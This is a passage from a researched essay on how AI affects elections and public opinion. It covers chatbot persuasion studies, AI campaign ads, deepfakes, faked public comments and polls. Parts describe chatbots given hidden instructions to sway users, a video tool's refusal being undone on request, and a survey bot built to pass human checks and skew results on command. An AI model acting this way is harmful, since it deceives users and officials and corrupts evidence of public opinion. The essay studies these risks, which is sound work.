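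Whether these conversations change votes depends on who has them and what they are about. Velez and colleagues expect that the users who bring up politics mostly follow it closely already, and such people are usually the hardest to persuade. But NPR found voters using chatbots for minor races, which get little news coverage and can be decided by a few hundred votes. Even an engaged voter may know nothing about the candidates for county council, so a chatbot may have as much room to persuade there as it had on the Massachusetts psychedelics measure.

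A chatbot may also make voters more certain of what they already think. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbots might select information that reinforces a voter's existing leaning, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". That would change few minds but could raise turnout, since confident supporters are more likely to vote.

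More people may start asking chatbots for help with choosing a candidate. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans, 48% of those aged 30 to 49 said they would be comfortable doing so, compared with 22% of those over 65. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that this share has risen since 2025, although 57% of the people who get news this way say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Lee reports that the share of people in South Korea who get news from chatbots every week doubled in a year to 14%, compared with about 10% worldwide.

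### AI answers that nobody asked for

Many more people see AI-written text in search results than ask a chatbot about politics. Eddy (2026) found in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of American adults see AI summaries there at least sometimes. In the consultants' survey that Xinhua describes, two in five voters had received details about the election from an AI summary. A voter who searches for a candidate's name may get an AI summary without wanting one, so nobody has to find an audience for it.

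However, nobody has shown that search summaries persuade voters. A summary is a few sentences that people read before moving on to something else, so it is more like the brief mentions of basic income than a seven-minute conversation. But the reader has just asked about the candidate, whereas Velez and colleagues' participants had usually asked about something else. An experiment that changed the summaries some voters saw would help settle this.

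Political groups are already trying to influence what chatbots say. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a service that tracks what language models say about candidates and recommends ways to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite most. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic, according to Xinhua. If a campaign can get its material into the sources chatbots use, it can reach voters without paying for each view. Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have larger effects than the secret instructions in their study, but they didn't test this.

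The companies that run chatbots can reach voters even more directly. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, about nine in ten chatbot users. OpenAI could change ChatGPT's instructions for all of them at once, at almost no cost. It says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT's answers politically neutral, but outsiders can't see how it trains the models.

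With an audience that large, even a very small effect could matter. Facebook's 2010 message raised turnout by less than half a percentage point, but about 60 million people saw it. If ChatGPT's roughly 115 million American users responded to secret instructions as the participants did on the yes-or-no question about basic income, about 1.1 million of them would change sides. But the margin of error is wide, and the true number could be zero or more than four million. Unlike the participants, most users also aren't paid $4 to have ten conversations a week, and many would have firmer views about a candidate than about basic income.

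Such an effort would also be hard to keep secret. As Velez and colleagues point out, a chatbot can only persuade people through what it writes, so independent auditors could send it the same questions every week and look for changes. An audit is less likely to catch one or two sentences that appear only for certain users in certain conversations, but those messages had little effect in the experiment. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, which auditors and users would be more likely to notice.

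## What did AI-generated content do in recent elections?

Chatbots with secret instructions are only one of the ways people have expected AI to tip an election. Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023) reports that Nancy Gibbs, who directs a Harvard research centre on media and politics, expected 2024 to be remembered as "the first AI election". Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or recordings of real people) to "an atomic bomb". The computer scientist Hany Farid wrote in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* that AI misinformation would certainly affect the result, but that nobody knew by how much. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that 16 American states passed laws on AI in campaigns.

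Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, who writes on free speech, recalls that up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters got phone calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Biden won it easily, even though supporters had to write in his name. Donald Trump shared an AI-generated picture of Taylor Swift endorsing him, and Swift mentioned it when she endorsed his opponent. Calvet-Bademunt adds that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no significant evidence that AI had changed the results of elections in Britain, France and elsewhere in Europe.

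### Were the fears exaggerated?

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that fears about AI-generated content in recent elections were overblown, mainly because mass persuasion is hard whatever tools a campaign uses. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections, yet field experiments keep finding that political advertising has very little effect. In one experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on what people knew, how they felt about the candidates or whether they voted. Commercial advertising isn't much more effective, since a 1% increase in spending typically raises sales by about 0.1%.

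Their other reasons concern the audience. Most voters have had a party loyalty since they were young and judge new information by it. They also have far more to read and watch than they have time for, so a fake has to compete for their attention. Simon and Altay think that politicians' willingness to lie did more damage in 2024 than AI did. They suspect that people fear AI propaganda partly because they overestimate how gullible others are.

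Simon made much the same argument in 2023, before the elections, which counts in its favour, but 2024 wasn't a demanding test of it. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, found only about $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2024 cycle. So little advertising could not have changed many votes, however persuasive it was. Unpaid material was more common. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites a study in which roughly 12% of the images in ordinary users' posts on X about the presidential election were AI-generated.

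One reply to Simon and Altay is that AI may have had effects that nobody detected. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* agrees that the fears were overblown, but says that researchers lacked data and that the findings may not apply to local elections or to other countries. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI had no effect, but a poor defence of the original forecasts, because effects as large as those forecast would have been easy to detect.

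Even a small effect from AI content could decide a close election. Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2024 by 220 seats to 215, and their combined margin in the three closest seats they won was about 7,300 votes. If about 3,700 Republican voters in those districts had switched sides, Democrats could have won all three seats and with them the majority. No study of AI content could rule out an effect of that size, but neither could a study of the weather or of a local newspaper's endorsements, so a narrow margin is no particular reason to suspect AI.

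The tools have also improved. In experiments since 2025, newer chatbots have been more persuasive than campaign advertisements, and video generators can now put a lifelike candidate in any scene. These improvements leave less reason for complacency, though even a more realistic video can influence people only if they watch it, and by 2026 campaigns were ready to pay for an audience.

### The American midterms of 2026

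The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI-made political advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for AI visuals in the advertising it already tracks (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). A commercial tracking firm estimates what each advertisement cost to show. In May the project's count was 33 advertisements and about $20 million in spending, and by 4 September it was 164 advertisements and just under $80 million. Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026) gives 220 advertisements and $137 million by 11 October. A week after the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a total of $187 million from Poynter, a journalism institute, which was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

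These figures are minimums. Of the advertisements Wesleyan had found by September, 69% carried no AI disclaimer, and staff can easily miss AI in a background or voice-over. The count also leaves out unpaid posts. Gueorguieva and her colleagues ran detection software on the websites, X posts and emails of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025, and found that AI content had increased significantly and campaigns often didn't disclose it. Detectors make mistakes, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure. Overall, candidates in states with laws on AI in elections didn't use measurably less of it, perhaps because most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content.

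AI advertisements were still a small part of the campaign. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) puts spending on all political advertising at almost $3 billion by 9 August, so the AI advertisements the group had identified by early September made up less than 3%. The spending still bought a large audience. At $50 per 1,000 views, the price campaign professionals gave for YouTube in 2024, $187 million would buy 3.7 billion views, or about 14 for every American adult. Television prices differ, and viewers in contested states saw far more advertisements than others did, but a lack of viewers clearly doesn't explain why these advertisements failed.

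Most of the AI-generated political advertisements that made the news attacked opponents. Chris Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, describes one in which Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, walks with New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and tells him "don't say affordable". She never said it, and the walk never happened. Xinhua describes another that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". A group called Citizens for Sanity mocked James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, in six advertisements. In one, according to PolitiFact, a lifelike imitation of Talarico talks about his "whiteness" and "masculinity" while a woman hurries her children past.

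*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes Talarico, who won his race, as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. According to Deck's figures, Republican-affiliated groups had made 90% of the AI advertisements. Republicans suffered what Javaid calls bruising losses up and down the ballot, and Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

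These results make it very unlikely that AI advertising gave Republicans a large advantage. It could still have had an effect, since without it Republicans might have lost by more, or by less if the fakes annoyed people. Presidential approval was low and voters were worried about the cost of living, which usually hurts the president's party. Conventional advertising didn't prevent these losses either. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) reports that the Republican side spent $267 million on Senate advertisements in the two weeks to 11 October, against $196 million for the Democrats. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many votes the AI advertisements moved in either direction.

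### What the chatbots told and made

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested whether chatbots would help spread false claims about elections. The testers took false claims about rigged machines and mass fraud from the social media feeds of people who deny election results, and put them to six chatbots. All six refused to endorse the claims, even when pressed, though they made some factual slips.

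The tools for making images, audio and video did much worse. Every one the testers tried produced convincing fakes, including a scene of someone stuffing a drop box with ballots and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. When asked whether the fakes were real, most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves. Some refusals were easy to get around. Runway, a video and image tool, replaced the ballots in a tampering scene with ordinary mail, but Google's Gemini put the ballots back on request.

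When the testers repeated the image tests in October, ChatGPT had improved and drew only cartoons when prompted about fraud. Gemini had stopped visibly watermarking its pictures, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. These tests show what someone could have made before the election, but not how many people did so or whether any voter believed the result.

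A wrong answer about when or where to vote could keep someone from voting more directly than a fake picture could. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit in which Kevin Greene of Princeton asked chatbots and search summaries practical questions about voting. When they answered, their accuracy was usually about 92% to 95%. It was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Errors that affected all voters equally would mostly cancel out between the parties, but errors concentrated among Spanish speakers might not. Few people asked chatbots about the election, though many more saw AI summaries in search results.

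### Elections that AI is said to have changed

Romania is the most famous case. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom most polls had put in single figures, came first in the first round of the presidential election with about 23%. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared that he had spent nothing. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Its reasons included the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign.

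The evidence that the Romanian president had declassified two days earlier was mostly about how Georgescu's videos were promoted. The intelligence services described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, and a man who had paid about $381,000 to users who promoted Georgescu. They also complained that TikTok had not marked Georgescu's videos as political, so they escaped the limits it placed on his rivals' material. None of this required AI-generated videos. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

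Paid promotion and TikTok's ranking could well have mattered, since they made an obscure man visible. But it is hard to say how many of his votes they account for. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place, so without the promotion he would have had to lose roughly that many to miss the run-off, or fewer if some had gone to that candidate. (Second and third place were less than 3,000 votes apart, so a much smaller influence could have changed who faced him.)

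Many Romanians also wanted a candidate like Georgescu. The authorities barred him from the new election in May 2025, and another nationalist, George Simion, took 41% in the first round before losing the run-off. Some of that support probably came from anger at the annulment, so it doesn't measure opinion the previous November, but it is hard to attribute to a few weeks of TikTok videos. The Romanian case is decent evidence that hidden payments and a platform's choices can help a candidate, but it provides almost no evidence about AI content.

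Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a deepfake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes. Slovakia restricts campaigning in the last 48 hours before a vote, which made the recording harder to answer. Exit polls had put Šimečka's party ahead, but it lost to Robert Fico's Smer.

The exit polls can't show that the recording worked, although people often cite them as a sign that it did. Pollsters interviewed people after they had voted, so anyone put off by the recording would already have reported voting for someone else. The gap between the exit polls and the count must come from errors in the polls. Smer won by about 148,000 votes. To change which party came first, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 voters from Šimečka's party to Smer, or keep about 148,000 of his supporters at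 home. That is possible in a country where around three million people voted, but nobody has shown that anything close to it happened.

Local elections may be more vulnerable, because voters know less about the candidates and newspapers are less likely to expose a fake. Gueorguieva and her colleagues mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who partly blamed his loss on a deepfake advertisement, but a defeated candidate is a poor judge of why he lost. A rival also had to get the advertisement in front of voters, and an ordinary attack advertisement might have done as much damage.

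### How Iran borrowed an audience

Influence operations can also reach readers without paying for views. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped an operation in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write articles under their names. The operatives aimed to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed reports that Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles seemed authentic enough that "it was being published by legitimate outlets".

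Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics*, an analysis from before the 2024 election, points out that hardly anyone sees the vast majority of misinformation stories. Placing articles in a local newspaper avoids this problem because the paper already has several thousand readers who trust it, whereas a new website has none. The operatives only had to convince an editor, and editors short of staff and money have reason to welcome free articles.

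AI made this easier, but it had worked before without AI. In 2020, over two years before ChatGPT came out, The Daily Beast exposed at least 19 invented writers who had placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications. That operation was similar in scale to the Iranian one, but it needed people who could write publishable English, while the Iranian one could leave that to ChatGPT. Both relied on editors not checking whether the writers existed, which a phone call might have revealed.

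Nobody seems to have measured how many people read the Iranian stories, let alone whether the stories changed any opinions. OpenAI could see what the operatives asked ChatGPT to write, but not how readers responded. It also sees only operations that use its own products, and not groups that run freely downloadable models on their own computers, so the disclosed operations are probably not a representative sample.

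### How anyone could find out

To know what AI-generated content did to an election, we would need to know how the same people would have voted without it, which nobody can observe because each election happens only once. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment made a related point about generative AI in general: when people add it to an already complex process and the results change, it is hard to trace the change back to the AI.

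Comparing candidates who used AI with candidates who didn't is a mostly useless way to measure AI's effect on election results. Gueorguieva and her colleagues found that challengers' campaigns produced significantly more AI content than incumbents' did. Challengers usually lose, so AI would look harmful to a candidate's chances even if it had no effect. Spending can make AI look helpful instead, because groups put money into races they think they can win, and a well-funded candidate will often have more AI advertisements and more of everything else.

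Polls aren't precise enough either. Suppose an advertisement shifts half a percentage point of the vote, which is enough to matter in a close state. A typical poll interviews around a thousand people, but a pollster would need about 157,000 people who saw the advertisement, and as many similar people who didn't, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference.

During the 2020 presidential campaign, a progressive group showed anti-Trump advertisements on social media for eight months to a randomly chosen part of a pool of two million voters in five states. Researchers then used public records to check who had voted. The advertisements made no difference to average turnout, but they seem to have raised it by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 among people who leaned towards Trump. Simon and Altay cite this as proof that such effects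 exist and are much smaller than commentators assume. An experiment with AI-made advertisements could use the same method.

Public records show whether someone voted but not for whom, so measuring persuasion requires randomising places instead of people. In Berlin's 2016 state election, the political scientist Anselm Hager had a party show its online advertisements only in randomly selected postal districts, then compared official results. The party's vote share was about 0.7 percentage points higher where the advertisements ran, although chance could explain the difference. A campaign could test AI's effect by showing an AI-made advertisement in a third of districts, a conventionally filmed one in another third and nothing in the rest. Comparing the two advertisements would separate the effect of using AI from the effect of advertising in general.

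Researchers can't ethically send a deceptive deepfake to random voters, but they can sometimes study one that somebody else has sent. If they had the New Hampshire caller's list of phone numbers, for instance, they could match it to voting records and compare turnout among the people on it with turnout among similar voters who weren't. With 20,000 people in each group, this could reveal a fall in turnout of about one and a half percentage points. Television advertisements allow a similar comparison, because they stop at the edge of a broadcast market and the voters on either side may be much alike.

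The effects of chatbots are harder to isolate because people choose what to ask. In an eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues varied the chatbot at random and left the rest to its users. They also tested whether influence might build up too slowly for one-off studies to detect. In seven weekly surveys, they found no detectable effect on opinion and no clear sign of one growing over time. The experiment measured opinions about basic income, not votes. But the participants were registered voters, so a similar study during an election could check whether people voted and ask whom they voted for.

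None of these designs would detect an effect that reaches everybody. In August 2024 Trump claimed that AI had produced photographs of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris, but the crowd was real and thousands of people had seen it (Atlantic Council, 2024). Josephine Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worried midterm voters would start to doubt real content as well as believe fake content. If deepfakes make people doubt real photographs, the doubt spreads to those who never saw a deepfake, including every control group.

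## What happens to online voice as evidence of public opinion when AI can produce it?

AI-generated text can influence policy without persuading any voters. Politicians read letters, regulators count comments and journalists quote polls because these are supposed to show what people want. If someone fakes enough of them, an institution may mistake the fakes for the views of real people and respond to them.

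### Letters to 7,200 legislators

In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Cornell University political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe how they tested whether AI-written letters could fool elected officials. In 2020 they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. They trained GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on these letters to write new ones. They emailed about 7,200 state legislators 32,398 letters, some written by students and some by GPT-3, and compared how often each kind got a reply. They reasoned that a busy office wouldn't answer a letter that was obviously robotic.

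The AI letters got replies only about two percentage points less often than the students' letters. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health. The AI letters' rate was slightly higher on education, though that could be chance, and about four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

The students weren't writing as genuine constituents either, so the experiment compared human fakes with machine fakes. It shows that GPT-3 could replace a human forger with little loss of effectiveness, but not how well officials can tell genuine letters from false ones. It also didn't test a flood of letters, since each legislator got only four or five. Nor does a reply show that a letter would influence a legislator's vote, because an office may send the same polite paragraph to everyone who writes.

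GPT-3 made some odd mistakes. In one email it named the writer as Rebecca Johnson and called her "a single father raising a daughter", and at least one legislator noticed. Newer models rarely make such mistakes, so the gap is probably smaller now.

### Eighteen million fake comments

Fake comments were a problem before language models could write convincingly. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped American internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021). About 8.5 million came from a broadband industry campaign and about 7.7 million from one college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The student,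 who wanted to keep the rules, used an automated script. The industry paid contractors more than $4 million, or about 50 cents a comment. The attorney general found no evidence that the internet providers knew about the fraud, according to *AG Report* (2021) in Today's General Counsel.

The fake comments were crude. Kreps and Kriner point out that only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total. Duplicates don't prove fraud, because many real people send form letters written by a campaign, but duplicates do make a flood of comments easy to spot. A language model could word every comment differently at almost no cost.

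The fake comments probably didn't affect the outcome. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already favoured repeal, and the two sides' fakes roughly cancelled out. American agencies also aren't supposed to count comments like votes. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) explain that the law requires agencies to consider the substance of the arguments in comments, not how many arrive. Both used to answer public comments as federal officials, and they say the few useful ones can get lost when there are many.

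Journalists do use comment counts, though, and in 2026 they cited 500,000 comments on a proposal to change how the federal government awards grants, when the true figure was about 164,000. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) traces the error to a flaw in the government's comment website. The site let commenters say how many people they represented and added that number to the public total unchecked, so commenters could inflate the count without AI. In a test, the total for one proposal went from 310 to over a million by the next day. The government removed the question from the form in September 2026.

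### Emails to the air regulators

Local regulators are easier to impress than the FCC because they hear from so few people. In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for 17 million people around Los Angeles considered rules to gradually replace gas heaters with electric heat pumps. Most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments, but these rules drew more than 20,000 opposing comments. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

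Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that a consultant named Matt Klink hired CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", to produce the emails. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. One email thanked the head of the agency for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted. The staff then contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Five answered, and two of them had sent a letter while three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were typical, the share of names used without the person's knowledge could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

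Klink said the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide", but he said so in a sponsored trade magazine article, where he had every reason to boast. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026), on a blog by environmental law scholars, agrees that the emails had some influence. The gas utility and its allies had also encouraged mayors to testify and to pass resolutions against the rules, so the board would have faced strong opposition even without the emails. Still, the rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted the other way.

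Something similar happened around San Francisco, where regulators were considering a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. According to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026), at least 85 of the letters against the rule came from a software company that uses AI. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Ten people named as senders of opposing emails told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent them. In spring 2026 the regulators' staff recommended delaying the rule by a year, and the Council claimed victory. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails in favour of a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them knew nothing about the emails.

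In all three places, people found their names on messages they say they never sent. It is much less clear that AI wrote them. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in the Los Angeles campaign, though the company offers it to personalise messages. Nobody has shown that either set of air regulators would have decided differently without the emails. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

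British officials caught a far larger attempt. In 2023 the health department consulted the public on smoking and vaping, and it identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as the work of bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Counting every response would have made it look as if 81.3% of respondents opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, when 79.6% of those left after removing the bots supported them. The department excluded the bot responses, and the ban went ahead.

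These bots were also clumsy. They ticked boxes and wrote nothing, and almost all answered the same three questions. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) points out that the Guardian called them AI but the study doesn't. The department refused to release the data that outsiders would need to check its classification, and the researchers couldn't tell who had sent the responses. Bots that wrote a different paragraph each time would have been harder to find, so the cases that were caught may be a poor guide to what is happening now.

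### Real people who write with AI

A letter written by a chatbot can still express what a real person thinks. About half the emails to one Labour MP's office in Britain now involve AI in some way, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* (2026). In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which AI may have caused a surge of requests to government. Some German social courts, for example, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. Presumably, many of the people behind such surges already had a grievance but had been put off by the paperwork.

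Software that detects AI-written text is much less useful here than it sounds. A councillor who receives a letter needs to know whether the person who signed it exists and agrees with it, and it hardly matters whether that person wrote it themselves. A detector would reject a real constituent's letter if AI had written it, along with the fakes, and would accept fake letters written by people a forger had hired.

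One real person can also be counted many times. Planning Magazine describes a British AI service that lets someone object to housing projects and sends the objection to every project under review. An official who counts these objections will overestimate how many people are opposed, even though none of the objections are fake.

### Polls without people

Many polls now take place online, where AI can answer them too. This makes polling a less reliable alternative if letters and comments can't show what the public thinks.

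In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a system that fills in questionnaires while posing as a person with a particular age, income, education and home state. It tracks its earlier answers to stay consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the standard questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the system always typed 17. It got 95.5% of state capitals right when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree, and 30% when posing as someone who hadn't finished high school. It could also follow an instruction to push a poll's result in one direction.

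It takes far fewer fake responses to distort a poll than a public consultation. If 1,000 real people split 510 to 490 on a policy, 21 fake respondents on the losing side would reverse the result to 511 to 510. Another 21 emails to the Los Angeles regulators would have been barely noticeable among the 20,000.

Getting those 21 into the poll is the hard part. Polling companies usually invite a sample from a panel they have already recruited. If the panel had 100,000 members, about 2,000 of them would have to be fake for 21 to turn up in a poll of this size. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection in *Reply to Westwood*. They argue that Westwood's system completed questionnaires that somebody handed to it, while a fake panel member would have to build up a believable history, use devices that don't give it away, and avoid looking like the other fakes. Westwood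 also didn't release the code, so other researchers can't repeat the tests.

This reply makes a good objection, although the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected it, and one of its authors works for the survey company Prolific while another used to advise the company. Westwood showed that the usual checks no longer identify a human, but not that AI respondents have distorted a published poll. Westwood cites an estimate that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, but it comes from a data-quality firm and covers every kind of fraud, including people who rush through questionnaires for money.

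The dispute also affects research on AI persuasion. Chen and colleagues recruited participants for their chatbot experiments through Prolific. Westwood found that the system could guess what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it, so a panel with many such respondents might make chatbots look more persuasive than they are. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility is another reason to prefer experiments in which researchers can check what people did outside the survey.

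### Agreement among accounts

Warnings from 2026 go beyond fake letters and fake respondents. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect groups of AI-controlled accounts to join online communities, learn how people there talk, and work together to make an opinion look popular. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* warns that an illusion of widespread agreement can change what people think and consider normal.

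The warning about AI bot swarms is mostly a forecast. The article in the journal Science is a policy piece and doesn't report an experiment in which a swarm changed a community's opinions. Gary Marcus, one of its authors, says such swarms are now emerging. But in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, he also concedes that researchers struggled to detect any direct persuasive effect from earlier bot networks, including the one Russia ran on Twitter in 2016. Those bots mostly copied and pasted, so better ones might have more effect, but no one knows how much more.

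A swarm of AI accounts could mislead officials and journalists even if it never influenced the community it joined. A reporter who wants to know how people feel about a new tax may search for it on X, find hundreds of annoyed posts and write that the public is furious. Even before AI, such posts were poor evidence of public opinion, because a small share of users write most of the political posts.

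The Max Planck Society's list of possible defences includes detecting statistically unlikely agreement, but successful campaigns also produce such agreement. In 2006, hundreds of Kuwaitis suddenly repeated the same slogan and wore the same colour because KuwaitJunior and its friends had organised them. A detector that looked only for coordination would have flagged them.

### Officials who believe everything, or nothing

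An official who doesn't know how many messages are fake can make two opposite mistakes. Suppose a regulator receives 1,100 objections to a rule. It usually gets 100 genuine objections if few people mind a rule, and 1,000 if many do. A lobbying group may have added some fakes, and the regulator considers every number from 0 to 20,000 equally likely.

Suppose a regulator receives 1,100 objections to a rule, some of them faked by a lobbying group using AI. If the regulator takes them all at face value, the rule looks very unpopular, and the regulator may drop it even if 1,000 of the objections are fake. If the regulator allows for fakes, the total could be 100 real objections and 1,000 fakes, or the reverse. Both are equally likely, so the sensible response is to ignore the total. But if 1,000 real people did write, they have lost their influence because of fakes they had nothing to do with.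 They would lose it even if the lobbying group had sent nothing, as long as the regulator suspected that it might have.

Expressing a political view online took little effort even before AI, and officials could already see that signing a petition takes less effort than marching, with writing a letter somewhere in between. Kreps and Kriner note that politicians have traditionally taken mail seriously because it takes effort to write, but AI can now produce a convincing letter in seconds. They expect officials to rely less on the volume of mail and more on polls and town meetings. That seems likely, though nobody appears to have measured whether officials have started to take genuine letters less seriously.

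Officials probably won't discount everyone's online messages equally. A minister who dislikes a petition can say that bots signed it, and the signers will have trouble proving otherwise. A lobbyist who can meet the minister in person doesn't have this problem. The people who depend most on email and online forms are those without contacts, money or free time.

Each alternative leaves some people out. Public meetings suit people who have free evenings and don't mind speaking in front of strangers. Polls can reach a better cross-section, but AI can answer the cheap online ones. Fees and extra steps are the quickest defences for an overloaded office, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that they often make access to public services less equal. Bot Mutiny reports a similar warning from Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, who said that every barrier against bots in consultations also "makes it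 harder for real people to take part".

Verifying identity is more promising, at least in democracies. An agency could check each commenter against the electoral register without publishing any names, which would stop comments from invented citizens and repeat objections from the same person. But it wouldn't show how much anyone cares, because a verified person may have done no more than press a button. And in a country like Kuwait, where people have gone to prison for posts, a system that links every opinion to a name would frighten off the critics an honest official most needs to hear from.

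Crowds become more valuable as evidence of public opinion when AI makes letters less reliable. AI can write 20,000 emails, but it can't gather a crowd outside a parliament. A campaign can pay people to stand there, but it has to pay each of them and risks one of them telling a reporter. If officials stop believing what they read online, the strong reading, in which only visible joint action counts, will describe politics better than it did before AI. This is an inference from the incentives, and no study yet shows officials shifting their attention from emails to demonstrations.

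### Can a fake crowd start a real one?

One reply is that fake support might bring out real support, because people who keep quiet when they think they're alone could speak up if an invented crowd seems to agree with them. Clay Shirky's argument about shared awareness works the same way, except that the protesters he describes learned something true about how many others agreed.

The Los Angeles campaign comes closest to an example. Government Technology, which republished the Los Angeles Times investigation, includes a campaigner's account of contacting more than half a million people. If all 20,000 emails were genuine, at most 4% of those people responded, about the same rate as for a charity's postal appeal. So a high total alone doesn't show that a campaign invented its supporters. This campaign may have found people who disliked the rules and made it easy for them to say so. But at least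 three of the five people who answered the agency hadn't sent an email.

Exposing fakes can also prompt real opponents to act. After the Los Angeles Times published its investigation, environmental and health groups held a press conference and demanded an inquiry, and the decision was in the news again months after the board voted. Most of those who responded were established organisations rather than citizens speaking up for the first time.

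Some evidence suggests that showing people how many strangers have taken part persuades few of them to vote or donate. Facebook's 2010 count of users who had voted had no detectable effect on turnout when shown without friends' photographs, and the Save Darfur group's display of a million members may even have discouraged donors. A fake account that spent months getting to know people might influence them more than such a count, but nobody has tested whether it could get them to march.

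If AI-generated support online drew people out to protest, officials would see a real crowd that was wrong about how much support it had. Many Egyptians clicked "yes" on Facebook before the protest of 25 January 2011, and this probably gave courage to the first few thousand who turned up. If half the clicks had been fake, neither the protesters nor the police would have known.
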